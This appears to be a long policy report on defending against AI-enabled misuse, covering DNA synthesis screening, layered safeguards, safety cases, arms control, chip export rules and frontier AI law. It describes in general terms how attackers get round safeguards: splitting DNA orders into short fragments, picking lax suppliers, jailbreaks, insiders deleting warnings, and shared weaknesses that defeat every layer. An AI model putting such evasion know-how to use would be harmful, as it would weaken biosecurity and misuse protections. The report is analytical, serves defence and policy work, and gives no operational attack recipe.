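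The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. An attacker without federal funding can therefore look for a supplier that does not screen, and that supplier would not be violating the policy.

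王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises expert reactions first reported by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary screening to verified screening, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that people could evade screening by using pieces shorter than the 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. She adds that biologists can also alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it.

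Congress could close the gap for private buyers, and bills on screening are before both chambers. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law that covers every supplier and requires screeners to be tested against AI-designed sequences. An open letter of 3 June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), also calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from one of the letter's organisers, lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. These companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that another industry would run. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, perhaps because firms that screen must compete with firms that save money by not screening.

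American law cannot directly bind a foreign supplier that never sells to the United States. The European Commission has included synthesis screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects US rules to spread partly through trade, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. Suppliers that do not seek American customers would have no such incentive, and attackers may look for those suppliers.

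### When attackers can choose their supplier

Suppose ten companies sell DNA. Nine stop 95% of dangerous orders and one stops only 20%. The table shows the chance that a dangerous order gets through, again with invented numbers.

| Invented case | Attacker picks a supplier at random | Attacker knows which supplier is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Nine suppliers stop 95%, one stops 20% | 12.5% | 80% |
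| The nine improve to 99% | 8.9% | 80% |
| The weakest improves to 95% | 5% | 5% |

If attackers know which supplier has the weakest screening, improvements at the others do not stop them. A company that improves its screening may see fewer dangerous orders only because they have moved elsewhere. AI developers face the same problem. Zhipu, for example, switched from copying Fable to copying less well-protected models.

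The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio takes account of this in its goals for 2030, set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants attackers to have no easy way to tell which suppliers are lax. In the example, this uncertainty alone would cut the attacker's chance from 80% to 12.5%. The new US policy may make this last goal harder to achieve, because a public list of approved suppliers also helps people identify the unapproved ones.

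Attackers can also try several suppliers. If ten suppliers each stop 95% of dangerous orders and their mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries all ten has a 40% chance of success. Reporting flagged orders to the FBI reduces this risk, because the first refusal can start an investigation before another supplier fills the order. If every supplier used identical software, trying more of them would not help the attacker, but an order that fooled the software would get through everywhere.

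### Limiting an outbreak

If screening fails and someone releases a pathogen, the damage depends on how soon people notice and how easily the pathogen spreads. Infections that double every four days grow from one to 128 in 28 days and to 1,024 in 40 days, so finding the outbreak 12 days earlier means facing an eighth as many cases.

Disease surveillance usually begins with doctors reporting unusual illnesses, which is slow when people are infectious for days before they feel ill. Testing sewage can reveal an infection before patients see a doctor. Tests for particular pathogens are cheap but miss new ones. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can detect unexpected pathogens, but it costs more and produces more results to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the US system is structurally incapable of detecting and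 responding to some kinds of threats. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, use the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring and discuss how to build systems that are always ready.

Vaccines take longer to help unless a stockpile already exists. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. AI may shorten the design stage, but manufacturers still have to test a vaccine on people and produce enough of it. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's contribution to biological defence deserves at least as much attention as the threat.

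Cleaner indoor air can help before anyone has identified the pathogen. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles, and suitable ultraviolet light can inactivate the microbes in them. In a well-mixed room, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the amount of virus people breathe in. If each infected person would otherwise infect 1.6 others, preventing 40% of those infections reduces the figure to 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks. If each would otherwise infect three others, the same reduction brings the figure to 1.8, so the outbreak still grows, but more slowly, which leaves more time to make a vaccine. Air cleaning does much less against infection by touch or during close conversation, and installing it in every school and office is expensive.

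Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness. These would also help in natural pandemics, so they are a good investment even if the fears about AI and biology turn out to be exaggerated, and nobody has to predict how much AI helps terrorists to justify them. They do little against a chemical attack, which doesn't spread from person to person.

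### Checks on payments and identity

Banks can also stop a fraud when the victim tries to pay. They can delay a first payment to an unfamiliar account, compare the account holder's name with the one the customer entered, and contact the customer about unusual transfers. A company can require a second employee to confirm a large payment by phoning a number already on file. This check works against both cloned voices and human impersonators, provided the employee makes the call.

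In the earlier example of a romance scam, the AI version cost $0.30 per person contacted and brought in $1.00 on average. Banks would have to stop more than 70% of the payments to make the scam unprofitable. If they stopped 80%, it would bring in $0.20 per contact and lose $0.10. Delaying payments also inconveniences honest customers, and scammers can ask victims to pay by a less careful route, such as cryptocurrency, which is the same displacement problem that DNA suppliers face.

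Identity checks help banks, DNA suppliers and AI companies exclude people they have banned and trace offenders. AI-made images can weaken checks that rely on a photograph of a document or a face on video, but a check against an independent record is harder to fool.

### The arithmetic of layers

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm can occur only if all of them fail. Suppose an attacker faces three layers that each stop 90% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

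Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all three layers in 5% of attempts, and that they work as before in the other 95%. The share that gets through is 5% plus 95% of 0.1%, or about 5.1%. This is roughly fifty times the original 0.1%, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Invented case | Share of attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers that each stop 90% | 0.1% |
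| The same layers, with a shared cause that defeats all three 5% of the time | 5.1% |
| A fourth layer that stops 90% but has the same shared weakness | 5.0% |
| A fourth layer that stops only 50% but fails for unrelated reasons | 2.5% |

A mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons from the existing ones can add much more protection than another good safeguard of the same kind. This is a strong argument for defences outside the model, because removing a model's refusals does not affect a DNA supplier's screening software or the air filters in a school.

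Testing each layer separately would not reveal how often the layers fail together. In the example with the shared cause, each of the three layers stops 85.5% of attempts overall. A tester who assumed independence would calculate that 0.3% of attempts get through all three, but the true figure is 5.1%. To measure this, testers have to attack the whole system. The 5.1% is also an average over many attempts, and an attacker who discovers the shared weakness can exploit it every time.

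Safeguards can fail together because they share software, for example if an AI company's classifier and its second check make the same mistakes. A dangerous sequence missing from NIST's list might likewise pass every approved DNA screener that relies on the list. Several safeguards can also depend on the same assumption, for example that an employee of a recognised institution has honest aims. An AI company, a university and a DNA supplier might all approve a researcher for that reason, so their three approvals would give little more protection than one.

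Insiders are an even more direct threat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards in the model less effective. An employee with the right permissions might approve a suspicious order and delete the warning about it. Companies can reduce this risk by putting different people in charge of approvals and records, preferably people who report to different managers.

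### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's residual risk is acceptable in a particular use. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards, and somebody has to decide how much of it to accept. AI developers borrowed the idea of a safety case from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The argument starts with a main claim, such as "this model adds little risk of a biological attack", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support or contradict.

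Suppose a developer estimates that 100 people a year will seek serious help with a biological attack from its model. It claims that its safeguards let 0.1% of them through, and estimates that 1% of those who get help would cause an epidemic they could not otherwise have caused, with each epidemic killing 10,000 people. The expected harm is 100 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. If the agreed limit is 50 deaths a year, the model passes. But with the shared cause of failure described above, the safeguards let 5.1% through, and expected deaths rise to about 510 a year. The developer's conclusion depends almost entirely on whether its safeguards fail independently.

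Testing can support a claim about how often safeguards fail, but only with many attempts to break them. If 300 independent attempts all fail, attacks could still succeed about 1% of the time. Supporting a claim of 0.1% or less takes about 3,000 failed attempts by testers as skilled and persistent as the attackers. A new jailbreak can then make the result obsolete.

The other numbers are less reliable. A developer can count the dangerous requests it detects but not the ones it misses. The laboratory trials covered only novices and older models, and no ethical experiment can measure how often a finished attack would cause an epidemic. A safety case is still useful because it makes the developer state each assumption where critics can challenge it. Its final figure deserves less trust than the list of assumptions. A careful developer would give a range and show which assumptions would change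 the decision if they were wrong.

### A pre-mortem on the first major attack

A safety case is an argument that a disaster will not happen, whereas a pre-mortem is an exercise in which people suppose that it has happened and work out what went wrong. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, applies this method to cyber, biological and chemical terrorism. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and three co-authors examine how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments, at different stages of a model's life, might contribute to an attack. They describe two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions.

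Each group has made mistakes recently. Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for contractors, the operator of a covert platform gave scientists access to Claude, and the US government's DNA screening rules leave out private buyers. An attack could exploit all three kinds of mistake, and correcting any one might stop it.

Casper explained some of the group's thinking to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The group defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws. The Binance theft far exceeded the financial threshold, but stealing money is not by itself terrorism. Applying the definition also requires judging what counts as "AI-enabled", since a terrorist might use a chatbot only to translate a letter.

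In the interview, Casper expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or computer systems. If the first attack to meet the definition used AI-guided drones, that would count against this forecast. Casper also expects the attackers to use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This second forecast is harder to test, because it rules out only a well-safeguarded closed model, and almost any safeguards will look poor after a successful attack. A fair test would use ratings of the model's safeguards made before the attack.

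Investigators would also have to identify the model the attacker used. A company may have records of what an attacker asked its service, but if the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, the only evidence might be on their computer. The first major attack would be a single case, so it could refute a firm prediction but could not show that the forecasters' probabilities were right. Foiled plots could provide more evidence, and sooner, if companies and police published enough about which models the plotters used and what stopped them.

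## What arms control and security studies contribute

One argument for interdisciplinary safeguards is that no single group can estimate the whole risk from AI misuse or reduce it alone. For example, someone who planned a biological attack with an AI model might leave traces with an AI company, a DNA supplier and the police, each of which would see only part of the plan. AI developers see what users ask for but not what happens in a laboratory. Biologists know which steps are hard. Intelligence services know who might want to cause harm, and only governments can compel companies to act or punish offenders.

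The claim about estimates follows from the risk formula used earlier, in which an error in any factor carries over to the total. An AI company could measure its model's effect on success rates perfectly and still overstate the risk tenfold if it assumed ten times as many attackers as there really are.

### Testing the premises

The premise about developers holds best in biology. In computer crime, the model often carries out the attack itself, so the developer's records can cover most of it. Users also sometimes tell the model about events in the physical world, as the group in Yemen did when it asked Claude why its rocket test had failed. If the attacker runs an open-weight model, the developer doesn't even see the requests.

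Biologists know the most about laboratory work, but they disagree about which step is hardest. SecureBio's researchers think basic skills are enough for the simplest kinds of misuse, while Montague thinks the main obstacle to a catastrophic new organism is finding out how it would spread. Experts can also misjudge the difficulty. Before the Active Site trial, they greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks.

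The premise about intelligence services is the weakest. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, which employed more than 50,000 people. Western agencies learned its scale from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five international security agreements. Agencies that missed so much for so long may well miss a lone novice who has told nobody.

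AI companies can ban users and DNA suppliers can refuse orders without waiting for a government, though only governments can jail people or force a company to act. Some governments misuse AI themselves, as in the surveillance cases described earlier.

The argument is therefore stronger for estimating risk than for reducing it. Estimating risk requires knowing every factor, but lowering any one of them reduces the risk. A hospital that installs updates promptly is safer even if it does not know who wants to attack it.

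Combining knowledge helps most when the evidence is ambiguous. In Anthropic's biology cases, the company had the conversations, virologists could judge what the experiments would reveal, and an intelligence service might know whether the institute also worked on weapons, but none of these would settle the question alone.

### What cooperation costs

Intelligence services can't tell a company everything they know without endangering their sources, and companies have to protect their customers' privacy and their own trade secrets. When the two cooperate, people may therefore have to act on conclusions they can't check.

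Requiring several bodies to agree also slows decisions and can block sound measures. If four bodies must all approve a measure, and each independently approves 90% of sound measures, about a third of sound measures will fail (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Letting each body act alone would avoid this, but each may then assume that another is dealing with the problem. It is probably better for several groups to advise and one to decide by a fixed date, so that everyone knows who is responsible.

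### Five agreements compared

Arms control has combined scientific, legal and intelligence work for decades. The table compares the five agreements that Wasil and colleagues studied. Their account ends in 2024.

| Agreement | What it controls | Who inspects | What happens to violators | A notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency reports them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Iran's secret programme |
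| START treaties | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Each country inspects the other | The two countries negotiate | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making, holding and using chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Members can suspend their rights or refer them to the Security Council | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining |
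| Biological Weapons Convention | Making, holding and using biological weapons | Nobody | Members consult one another | Biopreparat |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods | Nobody; each state runs its own controls | No formal penalty or means of expulsion | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |

The chemical convention has the strongest inspection powers. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another at as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection. The biological convention, by contrast, has a support office with three full-time staff and relies on members to report on themselves.

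Governments considered inspections for biological weapons. Experts began studying the options in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001. Its ambassador said a violator could still hide significant work at undeclared sites, and Wasil and colleagues also mention concern about companies' proprietary information. Both objections are hard to satisfy together because inspections intrusive enough to find hidden work would also expose more company secrets.

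Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The contrast between the chemical and biological conventions supports this, although five agreements that differ in many other ways can't prove it. Inspections alone are not enough. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's vetoes in the Security Council shielded Syria from stronger action.

Iran's secret nuclear work was exposed in 2002 by an Iranian opposition group rather than by inspectors. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The agency verified that Iran was complying, but this did not stop the United States from withdrawing in 2018 and restoring its sanctions. Iran then cut back its compliance.

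Arms control agreements bind governments and reach individuals only through national law. The chemical and biological weapons conventions both require members to adopt such laws. An AI treaty on the same model would do little about fraudsters or terrorists unless its members also passed and enforced laws against them.

### What inspectors could count

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how much of this experience carries over to AI. Their collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, is about AGI, hypothetical AI that would match or outperform people at most intellectual work.

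Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the country's non-nuclear weapons. AI is harder to inspect because its civilian and military versions look alike, and because it is used so widely across the economy and armed forces that a thorough inspection would expose valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" unworkable for general-purpose models.

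Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognise instead, as happened with rockets. Civilian and military rockets were at first deployed in the same way in the 1960s. Then armed forces moved their missiles into remote underground silos, while space agencies kept their launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Similarly, a "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military AI to carry digital marks or run on separate hardware. But a state could cheat by leaving the marks off, and the scheme wouldn't address fraud or terrorism, since criminals can use civilian models.

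Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2018 forecasts described earlier, is more hopeful because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate their production, and big data centres are hard to hide. Each chip can perform only a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors could compare a company's total computing capacity with the work it has accounted for and investigate the rest, which Brundage calls "dark compute".

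Even a small amount of unaccounted-for computing capacity could matter. If a company accounts for 96% of its capacity over a year, the other 4% equals all its chips running for about 15 days. That might be enough to train a dangerous model, or to adapt one it already has.

Model weights are harder for inspectors to count than chips, because a chip can be in only one place, while a thousand people can hold copies of the same model without anyone shipping anything. Inspectors might confirm that a company holds a particular model, but they could not rule out copies elsewhere.

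### The US rule on renting chips

US policy has moved towards controlling chips and away from controlling weights. The US has progressively tightened its export controls on advanced chips since October 2022, but for four years they left a large gap. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud did not fall under export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

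The November 2026 rule described earlier narrows this gap. Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide restricted companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, would reach this threshold. The rule adds together data centres that share a workload, so operators can't avoid it by spreading the work over several sites. It also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear chips sent there may end up elsewhere.

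The same rule formally removed an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Responsibility for the rule was also shared. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, but says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

Chip controls affect who can train a leading model or run millions of agents at once, but they do little to stop someone from using a published model. The weights of Beam, the open-weight model described earlier, would fit in the memory of seven H100 chips, less than a hundredth of the number that triggers the rule. Even for a large project, counting the chips does not reveal what they are used for, and Brundage notes that companies already disguise who controls some of them. Vaynman and Volpe add that Chinese firms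 such as DeepSeek have built competitive models despite the restrictions.

### Denial and deterrence

Export controls are a form of denial, which means keeping the means of attack from someone or making the attack fail. Deterrence by punishment leaves them able to attack but threatens to make them regret it. (Deterrence theorists also speak of "deterrence by denial", because people may not attempt an attack that they expect to fail.)

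The threat of punishment works best against states. A government has territory, an economy and a population that others can threaten, and it usually wants to stay in power. Denying it the means of attack is difficult, because it can pay for its own laboratories and train its own models. Threats are less likely to deter terrorists, who may be willing to die, or criminals, who may expect to stay anonymous. But these groups depend more on products that other people control, such as commercial AI models or synthetic DNA, so denial has more effect on them.

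For similar reasons, James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, is slightly more worried about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons than about states doing so. States have to consider retaliation, treaties and the danger to their own people. If AI let anyone make a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, Fearon thinks it is obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

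A threat of punishment deters an attacker only if the attacker believes the victim will identify it and respond. Suppose a government would gain $1 billion from a covert cyberattack and lose $5 billion if the victim retaliated. The threat should deter the government only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20%. Better methods of tracing attacks raise that chance, and Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence in the same collection, considers them useful in any strategy.

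Mueller points out that denial deters people only if an attempt takes resources. This weakness matters especially for computer crime. If an attempt takes almost no resources, even a tiny chance of success makes it worthwhile. A good spam filter therefore protects the people who use it but does not deter fraudsters from sending spam.

States can also be hard to punish. The FBI blamed a North Korean group for the October 2026 theft from Binance. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons have made North Korea safe from invasion, and that American military superiority has given Washington no noticeable power to change North Korea's behaviour. If so, companies like Binance can't rely on the threat of punishment and have to keep the thieves out.

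### Rivalry over AGI

The RAND collection is mainly about conflict between states, especially the United States and China. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when each side is unsure what the other can do and may assume the worst. In her view, faster development could make the world safer if rivals could follow each other's progress, though she concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate.

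Brundage argues that speed is itself dangerous because companies in a hurry are tempted to cut corners. As evidence, Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did so. Brundage also notes that outside testers once had months with some new models but had days or weeks by 2025, though better procedures may explain part of this change. The two essays are partly compatible, since competitors could share more information without speeding up.

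Fearon doubts that the first country with AGI could dominate its nuclear-armed rivals. To disarm one, it would have to destroy or disable almost every weapon at once, including those on submarines and trucks, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is only 13%. At 99.9% it is 82%, leaving nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one warhead survives. Fearon therefore thinks the fear of losing the race to AGI does not justify an all-out arms race or a preventive attack.

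This argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a leader who wrongly believes a rival is about to become invincible could still start a war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. If one country's project threatened the rest, its rivals could disable it by covert cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return.

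One difficulty is deciding when to act, because an AI project that threatens other countries may look much like one that doesn't, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. The uncertainty that worries Kreps would make it easy to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Sabotage may also be hard to keep limited. Mueller notes that states that expect their attacks to stay secret are hard to deter, and that small conflicts can grow into large ones. A country that is losing the AI race might welcome an exchange of attacks on AI facilities, because it has less to lose. If Fearon is right that AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another, the main reason for taking these risks is weaker than it looks.

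The proposal also relies on each side's projects being vulnerable to sabotage. American AI development is spread over several private companies with many data centres, and Mueller doubts that it could easily be made vulnerable enough to reassure China. Making it more vulnerable could also conflict with protecting the weights from theft, since some defences that keep spies out of a data centre also keep saboteurs out.

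Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate this objection and argue that states can already sabotage one another's projects, so the choice is between clear expectations and dangerous improvisation. This is a fair point, but it supports talks and agreed limits at least as much as it supports sabotage. Brundage would reserve threats of force for extreme violations of safety standards. That would make it clearer what provokes an attack, but states would have to set the standards first.

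### The dangers of treating AI as a security matter

Scholars of international relations use the word "securitisation" for presenting an issue as an urgent threat to justify measures that people would otherwise reject. Critics worry that securitising AI will concentrate power, excuse secrecy and feed an arms race.

The critics have evidence for each of these concerns. In June 2026, OpenAI limited a new model to customers whom the US administration had approved. The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose would have stricter rules for outsiders than for its members, and they acknowledge that some forms of AI governance could entrench the leading companies. Secrecy can hide mistakes as well as sensitive information. For example, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab school strike almost nine months later.

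An arms race can begin even if neither side wants one. Kreps describes the "security dilemma", in which one state's attempts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Chip controls may have this effect by giving China more reason to build its own supply chain. Brundage warns that a divided chip industry could make computing power harder to track and leave both countries with less reason to negotiate, which would weaken the best available basis for an AI agreement. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but notes that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate because doing so attracts investment.

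Defenders of the security approach can reply that it sometimes produces more openness. Under the first START treaty, each country kept inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile that the treaty limited. Rivals probably would not have accepted this if they had treated missiles as an ordinary industrial product. The state-linked hackers in Anthropic's records are also a security problem, regardless of what people call them.

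This reply addresses the objection about secrecy better than the one about concentrated power. A government that restricts access to a model can partly address the concern about power by publishing its criteria, allowing appeals and setting an end date, but it would still be deciding who may use the technology.

### AI as a normal technology

A different objection is that AI is less exceptional than the security approach assumes. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for this view. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They think defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, since a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They prefer building resilience to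 restricting access to powerful models, because they think restrictions would be hard to enforce and likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, agrees that past technologies, including printing and the internet, changed societies without making them ungovernable. But Makrehchi also compares AI to nuclear weapons because some failures could be irreversible, and notes that AI spreads far more easily than nuclear weapons, so treaties may be too slow. The paper recommends ordinary standards, audits and liability for most uses of AI, and capability thresholds, staged release and international coordination for extreme uses.

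The essay also suggests ways to tell which view is right. AI is behaving like a normal technology if audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and laws and schools adapt within years, but not if harm grows faster than oversight or institutions are overwhelmed within months.

History only partly supports the normal-technology view. By Makrehchi's own account, societies took decades to learn to govern the printing press. Many hospitals and small firms may also have too little time to prepare before open-weight models catch up with the leading ones. Resilience is still worth building in that case, but temporarily restricting the most capable models would give people time to build it.

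Adapting to misuse and restricting access suit different harms. Banks can adapt to AI-written fraud much as they adapted to earlier kinds, because each loss is limited and they learn something from it about the next attempt. A new pandemic could kill millions before anyone had time to learn from it, so the case for keeping the means of causing one away from people is much stronger.

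## Standards, law and outside inspection

Keeping dangerous AI away from attackers requires someone to decide which models are dangerous and how much protection they need. Developers mostly decide this themselves, under policies they wrote. Laws in Europe and some US states now build on those policies, and politicians in several countries want outsiders to check them.

### How a company safety framework works

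A safety framework is a developer's policy for handling the most serious risks from its models. The developer sets a capability threshold, tests whether a new model has reached it, applies the safeguards set for that level, and decides whether to release the model. The twelve policies METR compared share this basic design.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company identifies a risk, assesses how large it would be without safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. The framework's misuse thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

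The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood or severity of harm. "The model can guide a science graduate through making a known virus" would be a capability threshold, while "The model adds at most a 1% chance of an epidemic each year" would be a risk threshold. A laboratory trial could test the capability threshold, but testing the risk threshold requires estimating every factor in the risk formula, including how many people would try. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic, for example, was far too uncertain to show whether a model exceeded a 1% limit.

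### GPT-6.2 Astra, from threshold to release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 shows how much judgement the process involves. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical weapons and Critical, its top level, for hacking. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published the same month, describes safeguards at each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely while its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse before customers get access. For GPT-6.2, it also allowed only approved users to access the version that is more permissive about hacking, and then put the model on sale.

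OpenAI used its own judgement at several points. The Critical rating depends partly on what counts as a "well-protected" target. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had broken into the UK institute's hardest network but not into Irregular's. OpenAI chose the higher rating, although a company that wanted a lower one could have used the Irregular result to argue for it.

In biology, OpenAI had set no threshold for its test of automated laboratory work, so no result would automatically have required stronger safeguards.

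OpenAI judged that its safeguards made it acceptable to release a model with the highest danger rating. Outsiders can test some of those safeguards, but they largely depend on OpenAI's account of the rest.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The comparison is a useful check on vague promises, but it covers only what the companies have committed to do, so a company could score well and still apply its policy carelessly.

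### The draft US guidelines

The US government tried to describe a common process in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), a 2024 draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST.

Under the draft, a developer lists "threat profiles" before it trains a model. Each profile combines a type of attacker, a harmful task and the abilities that would help with it. For each one, the developer estimates how much damage a successful attack would do, how often attackers might try, and how much the model would add to the tools they already have. It forecasts the new model's abilities from those of similar models.

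The developer then decides how much risk is unacceptable and plans its safeguards and protection against theft accordingly. Once the model is built, the developer measures the risk and makes sure it is under control before release. After release, it monitors for misuse, responds to it and publishes information about how it manages the risk.

This process covers most of what the risk formula requires, including defences outside the model. The draft also describes the measurements as difficult, because success at one task may not predict success at a related one, methods for testing safeguards are immature, and real attackers may have more time or rarer expertise than the testers.

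Schuett, Williams and three other GovAI researchers commented on the draft in a personal capacity. In their submission, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, they objected that developers may not be able to tell whether the guidelines apply to them. The draft's definition covers models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at tasks posing a "serious risk" to security. The researchers estimated that at least 180 published models already met the size condition, but thought few if any posed serious risks. They suggested naming clear cases, such as any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They noted that specialised biological tools might fall outside the definition despite their potential for misuse.

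Schuett and colleagues' most important objection is to basing the release decision on a comparison between a risk estimate and a risk threshold. They would let developers use capability thresholds instead. They also want developers of the most capable models to adopt a safety framework and prepare a safety case before release, and they ask for advice on monitoring agents. The objection is persuasive given how uncertain risk estimates are. But a capability threshold does not remove the problem, because whoever sets it still needs some view of how much harm that capability would cause.

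NIST published a second draft of the guidelines in January 2025. Later that month President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for them, and in June the government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The guidelines were voluntary from the start, so a developer that ignores them faces no penalty.

### What the law requires

Binding law on frontier models, the most capable ones, comes mainly from the European Union and a few American states. The table gives the main terms of the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

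| Law | Who it covers | What they must disclose | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Technical documents for regulators, a public summary of training data and, for systemic-risk models, serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
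| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, a report on each new model and critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | A safety framework and incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

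EU law requires more than disclosure. A company whose model poses systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks and protect it against theft. The European Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since August 2026. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

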